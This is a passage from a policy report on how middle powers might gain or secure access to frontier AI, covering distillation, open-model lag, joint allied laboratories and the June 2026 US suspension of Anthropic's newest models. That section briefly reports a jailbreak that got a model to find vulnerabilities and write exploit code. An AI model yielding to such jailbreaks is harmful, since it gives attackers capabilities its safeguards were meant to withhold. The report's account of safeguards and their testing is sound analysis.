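where *p*(*v*) is the probability that the stronger model gives to token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the weaker model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The student learns which answer the teacher chose and also which alternatives it nearly chose. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the finished text. The formula then shrinks to −log *q* of the token that appeared, which carries much less information per example, so the follower needs more examples. In either case the method mostly pulls the student towards the teacher. It is a good way to catch up and a poor way to overtake.

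Firms and governments can close these routes to different degrees. A laboratory can stop publishing, but its old papers stay in circulation. Released weights do too, and Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice-president, argues that it is much harder to cut off a model when copies of it are all over the internet. But a developer can withhold its next model. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, that decision belongs to a handful of Chinese companies and, if it chooses to intervene, to Beijing.

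Distillation from closed models is the easiest to stop, because it needs continuing access. A laboratory can refuse suspicious accounts, limit how many queries each customer can make, or hide the model's intermediate reasoning. A government can block foreign followers from copying a company's best models at all while an order like the US government's to Anthropic in June 2026 is in force.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that AI systems that write and test software now do much of the work inside frontier laboratories, and that the best of these coding agents are American. A European team without them, he argued, would be slower from the start, and the gap would widen as the agents improved.

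### The measured lag of open models

Epoch AI compares open and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. An earlier Epoch analysis found a gap of three months, or 7 points. The one-month difference is too small to prove that the gap is widening, but it is no evidence that open models are about to catch up.

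Most of the catching up happened before that. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares the release date of each record-setting open model with that of the first closed model with the same Artificial Analysis score. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. By mid-2026 it was between 2 and 3.5 months.

Newer scores show how much the gap fluctuates. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) placed the leading open models 6 points behind the leader in late April 2026. In July, on a revised version of the index, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came within 3 points of Claude Fable 5. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 5 had raised the leading score from 60 to 63.

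The four-month figure probably understates the gap. Epoch likens the 8-point difference in scores to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out roughly eight months apart. Time lags and score gaps can differ because progress comes in jumps, and a follower may match an old leader just before a new one appears. The broader comparison that put China six and a half months behind also suggests that four months is on the low side.

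All of these figures describe the best open models, which Mistral does not make. In December 2025, before Mistral released Large 4, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) put European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Large 4 has presumably shortened that gap. But a European government that wants a lag of four months has to use a Chinese model, which it can buy from Mistral.

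### The case for deployment

In February 2026 two think tanks argued that middle powers should worry less about building AI models and more about using them. One was the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, whose press release appears on Wired-Gov as *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026). RUSI argued that Britain and Canada will not win a contest to build ever larger models, but that a model close to the best is good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses if people build it properly into their work. It made an exception for some military domains, where a model that is milliseconds faster than the enemy's may be necessary.

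Shipbuilding is one of its examples, and it shows why the argument is attractive. A yard might want a model to read its drawings, spot clashes between pipes and cables, and reschedule welders when a part arrives late. It would first have to digitise its drawings, connect the model to its planning system, and persuade foremen to trust the schedule, which could easily take two years. A yard that begins now with last spring's model will be far ahead of one that waits for the best model, and it can easily swap in a newer one later. The same is largely true of a hospital that wants to draft discharge letters or sort referrals, where patient records and staff time are more likely to cause delays than the quality of the model.

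The Foundation for American Innovation has a similar slogan but different reasoning. Its February paper argues that the race middle powers can still win is to adapt *frontier* AI to their governments and economies. One of the paper's four questions is which contracts, technical arrangements and institutions could guarantee lasting access to imported frontier models. RUSI's case works even with a model that is somewhat behind, but the Foundation assumes that middle powers will buy the best models and should spend their effort on putting them to use. If Washington cut off supply, RUSI's shipyard would carry on with the model it had, but the Foundation's plan would lose the frontier models it depends on.

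That difference explains how Anton Leicht, who wrote the paper with Dean Ball, could later become one of the sharper critics of fast following without changing his mind. He thinks middle powers should generally not build frontier models, but that having the best ones could matter a great deal.

### Why a few months might matter

Leicht accepts that a short lead is often harmless. If American researchers discover a new material a few months before Europeans do, but any product needs 24 months to reach the market, the head start hardly matters. He worries about a world in which the time to market shrinks.

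A constant lag in access to AI models can produce a growing gap in product quality if automation speeds up development. Suppose each round of designing, building and testing makes a product 20% better, and one manufacturer always gets new AI models four months before its competitor. If a round takes 24 months, the early manufacturer is a sixth of a round ahead, and its product is about 3% better. If automation cuts the round to four months, it is a full round ahead and its product is 20% better. With one-month rounds, it is four rounds ahead and its product is about twice as good.

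That calculation assumes the slower manufacturer can repeat everything its competitor did, four months later. Leicht gives reasons to doubt this. The leading manufacturer could patent its AI's discoveries first, and it would use data from its existing products to develop the next ones. He also thinks the lead might realistically be twelve months rather than four if the leading country kept its best models to itself.

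He therefore sees little value in following the leaders. He argues that a developer working independently of them needs almost as much money and talent as they do, but is four months slower. It never has the best model on the market, so it can never charge for one. He calls the result "a money drain". He roughly estimates that a frontier model built jointly by allied states would cost $500bn over four years. A developer that copies and distills the leaders' models can spend much less, but only while the leaders keep those models accessible.

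Leicht also expects American hostility. His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that Washington might welcome an allied open-weight model if it displaced the Chinese ones. Leicht replied that such a model would give every terrorist group the latest dangerous capability four months after its discovery, and would leave American companies only those four months to earn back their investment. Mistral already acknowledges that its Large 4 model could make real cyberattacks easier. The model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests in the company's tests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to refuse fewer.

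Mistral's experience partly contradicts Leicht. He doubts that a slower independent developer has any real niche, yet Mistral has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC, that pay for something other than the most advanced model. But Mistral is a poor test of his claim about cost. It has spent a tiny fraction of what the leaders have and, judging by the newest index, is well over four months behind them. Nobody outside the two leading countries has yet spent what it takes to stay that close. The comparison with China will be more informative. If Mistral gets as much compute as the Chinese laboratories and still can't match their models, the reason may be the distillation that Anthropic accuses them of, or talent.

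### The size of the frontier premium

RUSI and Leicht disagree mainly about the size of the frontier premium, which someone could measure. A sector's frontier premium is the percentage by which the value it gets from the best model exceeds the value it would get from a model a few months older. RUSI's case depends on the premium being close to zero in almost every sector. Leicht's depends on it being large in only a few fields, such as cyber defence and research, provided those fields decide who gets rich or safe. They could both be right, since the premium could be large in those fields and close to zero elsewhere.

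Prices are some evidence of whether staying close behind is enough. These figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) and use a July version of the index, which gave higher scores than the current one.

| Model, July 2026 | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 57 | $0.94 |
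| Grok 4.5 | 54 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 |

The last three points roughly tripled the price. The gap was even wider for a small DeepSeek model that the programmer Simon Willison pointed to. It scored 50 at about three cents a task, while the most expensive of the models that beat it cost nearly $3. A company that pays dollars when it could pay cents presumably thinks the better performance is worth the money, at least for its hardest tasks. This is weak evidence of a premium for performance, because buyers also pay for reliability, convenience and a supplier their lawyers will accept.

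The premium for the best models may be falling in coding, where the leaders earn much of their money. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue past $65bn. If so, some customers were paying for an advantage they no longer needed. But the tasks these models can't do may be the hard ones, and fixing one difficult bug may be worth more than fixing a hundred easy ones.

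In cyber defence, the value of a frontier model depends on whether defenders are allowed to use it. Mistral reports that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work (ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*). Lample says customers have complained that closed models won't help them defend themselves, or that they can't get access at all. For a French bank that fails an American laboratory's vetting, the frontier premium is negative, because the weaker model is the one it can use. For a bank that passes, the premium is positive. In testing, OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and a defender without it is more exposed if attackers have it.

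In science, a more capable model probably helps, but it is unclear by how much. Large 4's 13 points in science are its worst result, though the tests may be harder for every model. Science is also where the compounding Leicht describes would start. RUSI's argument rests mainly on hospitals and factories, the sectors with the least direct evidence. A health ministry could start to fill that gap cheaply by giving the same few thousand anonymised cases to the best American model, the best Chinese open model and Large 4, and having doctors mark the answers without knowing which model produced them.

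## Proposals for a joint frontier project of allied states

A follower like Mistral would offer little protection if the frontier premium were large in the fields that matter most and no ally could rely on the United States to share its best models. South Korea's programme would be too small to offer much more. Several governments could still try to build a frontier model together. In a 2025 brief, Public AI proposes an "Airbus for AI", an international public-private laboratory. Other proposals range from sharing computers that governments already own to spending $500bn.

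### Leicht's Moonshot

The $500bn proposal comes from Anton Leicht, who normally advises middle powers against building frontier models. In June 2026, days after an American order took Anthropic's best models off the market, he worked out in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) what it would take for middle powers to own a frontier model. He assumed that the best systems bring a decisive economic and military lead and that the United States is too erratic to supply them reliably.

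He argues that no single country could pay for the project or withstand American pressure to stop it. He told 80,000 Hours that his ideal coalition is the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. But he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at first, because each still hopes to get good terms from Washington on its own. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely core. Other states could pay for guaranteed access without getting a vote.

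The members would put in their money on the first day and could not withdraw it. In return, they would own the company and could sell part of it to private investors if it succeeded.

The company would copy the American laboratories. About seven founders with a record of good research judgement would run it, and most of the engineers would come from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, bringing working knowledge of methods their old employers don't publish. Leicht calls this a more or less legal form of industrial espionage, and warns that it is getting harder as laboratories divide their secrets among separate teams. The company would buy European and Canadian developers such as Mistral and Cohere for their staff and data, but would not build on their brands, because Leicht thinks top researchers believe these companies have already failed.

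Each member government would appoint an envoy, whom Leicht calls a czar, and only the envoy could deal with the company or give it instructions. This would be a politician of roughly ministerial rank with a staff of technical experts. The envoy would warn the company when it was about to cross a political red line, and tell the government when its demands were slowing the work.

Leicht expects a first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening. If all went well, the company would deploy a frontier model about two years after its own launch. It would then have to sell enough to pay for the next model. Governments would be the first customers, and might have to push private firms to buy as well.

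### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht presents his figures as informed guesses and says he is not an expert on chips or data centres. The sum of the items is close to his round total.

| Item, over four years | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class Nvidia chips, with data centres | $275–300bn |
| Payments to keep voters on side | $80bn |
| Staff | $65bn |
| Buying roughly half the existing AI companies | $25bn |
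| Rented chips and repurposed public supercomputers | $25bn |
| Grid improvements and power stations | $10bn |
| Electricity | $3bn |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3bn |
| Sum | $486–511bn |

Leicht's staff estimate contains an error. It allows $10bn for 150 senior researchers at $5–8m a year each, but four years at those rates comes to $3–5bn. The difference is about 1% of the project's total cost. A finance minister may care more that the remaining 3,000 staff would cost $40bn, or about $3.3m each per year.

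Three million chips would need 5–6 gigawatts of power, or a little under 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Running at full load all year, they would use 44–53 terawatt-hours. If the EU consumes about 2,500 terawatt-hours a year, that is around 2% of its electricity. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the $3bn for electricity would cover roughly one year of this use, so it looks too low for the whole project unless most of the chips arrive late.

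Spread evenly over the four years, the bill comes to $125bn a year, which can be compared with spending on past programmes. Brookings puts EU public purchasing at about €2tn, or 13.6% of GDP, which implies an EU economy of €14.7tn, or $17tn at Brookings's exchange rate. The comparison assumes GDPs of $4tn each for Britain and Japan, $2.3tn for Canada, and $1.8tn each for South Korea and Australia. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) provides the American figures for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon programme.

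| Programme | Cost per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, with Britain, Japan and South Korea | $125bn | 0.40% of $31tn |
| Moonshot, with only the EU, Canada and Australia | $125bn | 0.59% of $21tn |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo | about $100bn in today's terms | about 0.4% of US GDP |
| Capital spending of five American companies, 2026 | over $700bn | – |

The purchasing figures may be a few years old. If the EU's economy is nearer $20tn, the first two shares fall to 0.37% and 0.52%. Either way, the wide coalition's effort would be about the same as the United States' effort to build the atomic bomb or land on the moon. The five companies will spend more in 2026 than the project would in four years, though much of their spending goes on serving customers. Leicht guesses that his project would need about as much compute as one major American laboratory has already scheduled.

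The price also rises with delay. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that spending six months authorising the money would add at least $100bn, because chips would be scarcer, the laboratories further ahead and the US government more alert. This is no more than a guess, since he gave no calculation and chips of a given speed tend to get cheaper. Taken at face value, it puts the price at $600bn by December 2026, or 0.48% of the wide coalition's GDP each year. A two-year wait would bring it to $900bn if the price rose at a constant rate, and he expects it to rise faster than that.

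Leicht himself thinks the project probably won't happen. He invites sceptical readers to treat the essay as a reductio ad absurdum, and says he would still rather see the allies integrate with the United States. American companies would then build the models, and the allies would supply data centres, chip-making equipment and factories in return for access. He would change his mind if Washington blocked such deals and governments wanted the project, but he expects political awareness to come months too late.

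### The multinational blueprint

The Oxford Martin School published a cheaper plan seven months before Leicht's. The blueprint, by 29 researchers including Yoshua Bengio, proposes that middle powers train frontier models jointly and run them separately. Members would split the fixed cost of training, and each country would pay for its own inference and keep its citizens' data within its borders.

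The blueprint projects that the largest training run will cost $1.1bn in 2026 and $6.6bn in 2028, and the largest computing cluster $5.7bn and $20.6bn in the same years. Building a leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028 would cost about $40bn in all, roughly a seventh of what Leicht allows for chips and data centres. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. A laboratory runs many experiments and failed attempts for each model it releases, and its coding agents need chips too. The blueprint acknowledges that its figures are for single runs and clusters, and that leading laboratories may do several a year. It also notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5–10bn by 2026.

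The project's chips would come partly from public machines such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000, and from five planned gigafactories with at least 100,000 each. The gigafactories' combined minimum of half a million chips would be a sixth of Leicht's number. The blueprint projected that the gigafactories would be ready by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first ones in about mid-2028.

Machines in different countries also exchange data far more slowly than chips in the same building. In one common training method, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites then average their changes. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. Distant sites can exchange changes less often, but their copies diverge in the meantime. France's computing agency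 GENCI and the University of Bristol are working on methods of this kind, which also let each country keep its data within its borders. The blueprint still recommends a few core facilities because concentrated compute has some advantage.

This plan could plausibly produce one large, respectable model that its members control, but it is much less likely to keep them at the frontier. The version of *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* on the OECD's site, which does not necessarily reflect official OECD views, cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that clever design can replace money. Mistral's latest scores are poor support for that claim.

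The blueprint and Leicht also disagree about the value of a project that falls just short. The blueprint says the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because even a failed attempt would bring researchers home, produce good datasets and teach governments how to use AI. Leicht thinks a project that falls short would be no use in the emergency that justified it. Both can be right, because the side benefits are real but a government could buy most of them for much less than the price of a frontier laboratory.

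### The capability club and critical infrastructure

The club that ECFR proposed in February 2026 would spend even less. Its members would do joint research on alternatives to today's language models, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world. The EU would let other members use its gigafactories for a reasonable fee and get access to those members' computers in return. The club would also export AI to poorer countries, giving them an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers.

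Governments could start this quickly, and it would make better use of machines they have already paid for. It would produce a frontier model only if one of the research bets succeeded. ECFR accepts that a new approach would probably still need a lot of compute. Leicht adds that an American laboratory with more chips and researchers would probably find such an approach first. He would still include a few of these bets in a larger portfolio.

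Brookings would focus on places where it matters who controls the system, such as hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. A regulator may refuse to allow a Chinese controller in a water plant, however cheap it is, so a supplier from a middle power could win there without having the best model. Brookings suggests building on Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. Members would share large training runs when useful and adapt someone else's open-weight model when that was safe and cheaper.

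The main tool would be public purchasing. If EU authorities reserved 1% of their €2tn annual purchasing for such systems, suppliers could count on €20bn of orders a year, twice the public money on offer in the gigafactory tender. Brookings estimates that the whole plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years and acknowledges that existing European and national funds could plausibly provide only tens of billions.

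If the plan worked, a foreign government would find it much harder to switch off a member's grid software. But members would still lack the cyber and research abilities that only the newest models have, so the plan makes sense if most public services would gain little from using the newest models instead of older ones.

### American chips and coding agents

Leicht's project would depend on the United States, the country most likely to oppose it, because the US government can block exports of the Nvidia chips he wants. The US has reason to let China buy some of these chips, since a complete ban would push Chinese companies to make their own. A ban on exports to Europe wouldn't carry that risk, because Europe would go without the chips rather than make its own.

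Part of his answer is that Nvidia wants many customers, so it might lobby for the sale. The coalition would also threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials that American companies need, but that would leave it with less bargaining power to secure access. Brookings opposes using those supplies as leverage because that would invite a confrontation. It prefers stockpiling chips and supporting producers such as Japan's Rapidus. A stockpile would keep existing projects going for a while, but nobody is likely to assemble 3 million spare chips.

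Leicht also hopes that Washington won't take the project seriously until the chips have arrived. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his plan, because parliaments would have to debate $500bn in public and the company would have to persuade researchers to give up very good jobs. The company would have to convince legislators and researchers that it would probably succeed while Washington still expected it to fail.

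The project would also need American coding agents at first, and Anthropic restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Leicht budgets $3bn to buy access from a more willing company for the first 18 months. The project could also offer to host the supplier's agents on its own chips. After the 18 months, it would rely on its own agents, which would initially be worse. Chinese open-weight agents are a fallback, though he thinks they would make the project even harder. Getting agents looks easier than getting chips because several companies could supply them and the contract is small.

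### Retaliation and defection

Washington could also retaliate in areas unrelated to AI. Leicht mentions tariffs, intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine, and says there is no clever answer to that within AI policy. The coalition would need more power in general. A mild precedent came in December 2025, when American negotiators brought food-safety standards into the talks on the technology agreement between Britain and the United States.

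Brookings expects trouble from Washington even for its more modest plan. The US government could attach conditions to chip licences and cloud contracts, or impose tariffs on semiconductors under Section 232, the law that covers imports affecting national security. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led agreement on AI supply chains. Under the draft, recipients could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese organisation, but the draft did not name China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so it is weak evidence of policy. It suggests, however, that some officials want exclusivity from Pax Silica's signatories, which include the EU, Japan and South Korea.

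Brookings suggests presenting the coalition as a way to make supply chains more resilient, and staying inside Pax Silica where interests align. That might work for hospital software, but the supply-chain argument would be harder to believe for a company that openly aims to match the best American laboratories and whose models Washington would see as a security risk.

America could lure away one member, rather than punish them all, by offering it large data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht names Britain as an obvious candidate. A member that could get its contribution back would leave if the American offer and the refund together were worth more than it expected to gain from the project, allowing for the chance of failure. Without a refund, it would leave only if the offer alone were worth more than that. If the smaller coalition split $500bn by GDP, Canada would contribute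 about $54bn, so a no-refund rule would raise the price of buying it out by that amount.

The rule, however, has no effect until a government signs. Before then, the government still has *c*, and it will stay out if *b* + *c* is greater than *V*. A cautious government may be more reluctant to sign if it can never get the money back. *V* also depends on who else joins, so one large state's refusal could deter the rest. Brookings proposes a softer version, in which members lose access to shared computers and public contracts if they stop contributing.

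### Voters and treasuries

Leicht expects AI to become more unpopular while the project is under way. Voters' taxes would fund a technology that may threaten their jobs, and data centres would compete with them for electricity. He therefore sets aside $80bn for what he calls bribes, including guarantees on energy prices, payments to towns that host data centres, and dividends for people the project harms. The EU, Canada and Australia have about 520 million people, so this is roughly $150 per person over four years. That might satisfy people who are upset about their electricity bills, but it is unlikely to win over those whose professions are disappearing.

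The money is also slow to raise. Brookings thinks Europe could afford a common bond for AI, but changes to the EU's long-term budget need every member state's agreement, and new revenue needs national ratification. Opponents would probably challenge new common borrowing in court, and repayment of the EU's pandemic debt starts in 2028. Leicht points out that Germany has taken on debt packages of a similar size, which suggests individual governments could move faster than the EU.

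### Ward-Jackson's cheaper first step

Guy Ward-Jackson agrees with much of Leicht's diagnosis but worries that it will persuade governments to do nothing. In *The Future’s Not Set*, he proposes that the same countries first pool their strengths in the AI supply chain and bargain for access to American models. He concedes that the Netherlands has gained almost nothing this way on its own, since Washington can respond in defence, finance and trade, but a group would have more ways to hold out.

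Such a coalition could fall apart for the same reason as Leicht's, with members making separate deals, but it would have lost very little money. If it held together and still failed to get access, the governments would already have a working alliance for the larger project.

Leicht's estimate of the cost of delay allows a rough test of whether to bargain for access before building. If bargaining takes a year, the price of the project rises from $500bn to $700bn. Suppose bargaining succeeds with probability *q*, and success makes the project unnecessary. The expected cost is then (1 − *q*) × $700bn, which is below $500bn if *q* is greater than about 29%. This calculation ignores the cost of bargaining and treats access as being as good as ownership, which Leicht would dispute because a later president could withdraw access. But it also assumes that governments are ready to start building today,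 and they plainly are not. Bargaining doesn't delay the project while treasuries are refusing to pay for it.

Ward-Jackson is less convincing on reusing the alliance. If a coalition threatens Washington over access and fails to get it, it has shown that its threats don't work. Leicht's project would need the same threats to protect its supply of chips.

### Airbus, CERN, Apollo and the Manhattan Project

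Airbus is the most encouraging precedent, because European governments paid for a company that eventually matched an American leader. Brookings attributes its success to a proper corporate structure, its own balance sheet and binding orders from its first customers. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that produced standards and pilot projects but had little capital and nobody responsible for a product. Leicht's proposed company would have the structure and the capital, but its first orders would have to come from its member governments.

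Airbus's first airliner, the A300, entered service in 1974 with engines from the American company General Electric, which gained a customer, much as Nvidia would from a joint AI project. But Airbus had time to catch up, because an aircraft can sell for decades even if it arrives late. It built the A300 until 2007 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Leicht estimates that a frontier model would give the project about three months before it needed something more, and a model released late would compete with better ones from the day it came out.

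CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, shows that governments can share the cost of very large machines for a long time. The Oxford Martin School's blueprint borrows its principle that members pay in proportion to their means. However, CERN publishes its results, so members have little reason to fight over who owns them, and no company was racing it to sell the same discoveries. The blueprint notes that frontier AI depends on trade secrets, so members of a joint project would have to decide who may see the methods, who may sell the model and who may use it for defence. CERN's pace would also be a problem, since its member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and the machine started in 2008. The blueprint acknowledges that all these precedents would need considerable changes to be fast enough.

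The American programmes are closer in cost and urgency. Chessen and Martell contrast the Manhattan Project, a secret military effort to make one weapon, with Apollo, a public civilian programme whose inventions spread through the economy. They recommend the Apollo model for an American AGI programme because people distrust secret technology and a country gains most by using AI widely. Leicht's project would need elements of both models, since it would have to keep its methods secret while maintaining public support for its budget.

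A single government ran and funded both American programmes, and neither needed a rival's permission to buy its most important equipment. They also had an end point, so Congress could cut the space budget once astronauts had reached the moon. But a frontier laboratory falls behind within months if it stops spending, so the members would have to keep paying, starting at $125bn a year, until revenue from customers covered the costs.

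### Commitments by December 2026

By December 2026, no government had committed money to a project on the scale Leicht proposes. The closest to a joint laboratory was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December with the European Commission's support. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts its starting resources at more than €1bn. Private partners, including the German technology firm Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD, have pledged €800m of this over five years. The states plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year.

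The €1bn is about 0.25% of Leicht's budget, and part of it isn't cash. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the companies are contributing a mix of money, computing time and engineering help, but the launch document does not give the proportions. The states were still studying how to supply the processor hours.

Those hours are worth more than one would guess from the money. A hundred million hours a year equals about 11,400 processors running continuously, slightly more than the 10,000 chips South Korea plans to buy for its frontier programme. If they were all B200s working at 40% of capacity on one model, they would perform nearly 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, well above California's threshold for a frontier model. In practice, many of the chips will be older, they will be spread across several sites, and the laboratory will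 divide them among projects.

EFAI will study models of the physical world, new training methods and simulation, and does not intend to build a rival to Claude or GPT. Its founders consider this research too long-term for venture capital and too expensive for universities. A consortium of states will own the non-profit laboratory, which will choose its own projects. Work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its purpose is similar to that of ECFR's club, and it is structured like a small CERN. Leicht had complained in June that European institutions turn plans for frontier AI into underfunded basic research that will produce results too late.

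Canada adopted another part of the club on 30 October, when it joined the EU's shared supercomputer network. Its researchers and companies can now apply to use Jupiter. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that the country was open to adding its own planned machine to the network (*Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). That would be almost exactly the exchange ECFR proposed eight months earlier.

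Governments were also still supporting their own companies. A day before joining the network, Ottawa promised up to C$1.6bn to Cohere, which is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Carney called the merger an example of what Canada and Europe can build together. But Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports that the conditions on the funding include a Canadian headquarters and at least 1,000 new Canadian jobs. If every member of a coalition attached such conditions to its money, a joint company could not put its staff where they would work best.

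The Paris summit that launched EFAI also produced a joint declaration by eight large companies and the leaders of six countries, including Sweden and Croatia, which are not founders of EFAI. CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos* lists the signatories. Mistral and ASML said they would develop computing capacity in Europe for advanced models. Another 80 businesses presented about 30 projects worth just over €3bn, which would cover about ten days of spending at Leicht's rate of $125bn a year. President Macron said Europe could win the race and wanted to, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*.

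## The June 2026 loss of access to Claude Fable and Mythos

The American order that prompted Leicht's $500bn plan, issued on 12 June 2026, required Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and Fable was unavailable for 19 days. Most middle powers will never build a frontier model, so they need some assurance that they can keep using models built elsewhere. The June events are the best evidence so far of what that assurance would have to cover.

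### Mythos before the order

In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Because attackers could use the same skill, the company did not release the model publicly and instead offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

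The US government had a say in which foreign institutions got Mythos before any export control existed. In May, three Japanese banks reportedly received the model after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, while Anthropic turned down EU regulators (Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*). Digital Today reports that Anthropic told the EU it needed US government approval to provide Mythos, and that the EU took the matter up with the administration.

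### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was only for trusted Glasswing partners.

The government's letter arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, the order covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the only sure way to comply was to shut both models down for everyone.

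Anthropic's other models stayed available. By that wording, the partners who had joined Glasswing ten days earlier would have kept Mythos Preview and lost only its successor. Carnegie's account treats the two models as one, which makes the reversal look more complete than it probably was.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and found they could do the same. If so, foreign attackers could get elsewhere whatever the order kept from them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the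 flaw look small, but the government has not published a rival account.

### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

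Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and lawyers soon found problems with it. The regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order applied to anyone who was not a citizen or lawful resident of the United States. Commerce also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether either provision is enough, because it is unclear that answering a prompt exports anything. A user abroad receives text while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

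The government could reply that giving a foreign laboratory access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because the laboratory can distil the model from enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously work back from a finished program to its source code, but the rules don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The possibility of distillation seems no stronger a reason to treat access to a model as one.

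The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. For an ally, the strength of the legal case mattered very little. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it the same day, and a court would have had to move very fast to rule before the models came back.

### GPT-5.6 and the restoration

In a letter on 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The organisations that regained access were American.

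At about the same time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Carnegie's paper says the United States barred the public release. OpenAI makes the weaker claim that it limited the launch at the government's request, though a company would find such a request hard to refuse two weeks after a competitor had lost its best product overnight. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI added that it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". The government later dropped the restriction.

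Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and a significant amount of compute. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic's announcement included no comparable promises to allied governments, whose citizens had also lost access to the models.

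### What allied governments and companies did

Allied governments were divided in their reactions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Cyber specialists were less divided, and within a week of the order more than 100 senior American and allied experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift it.

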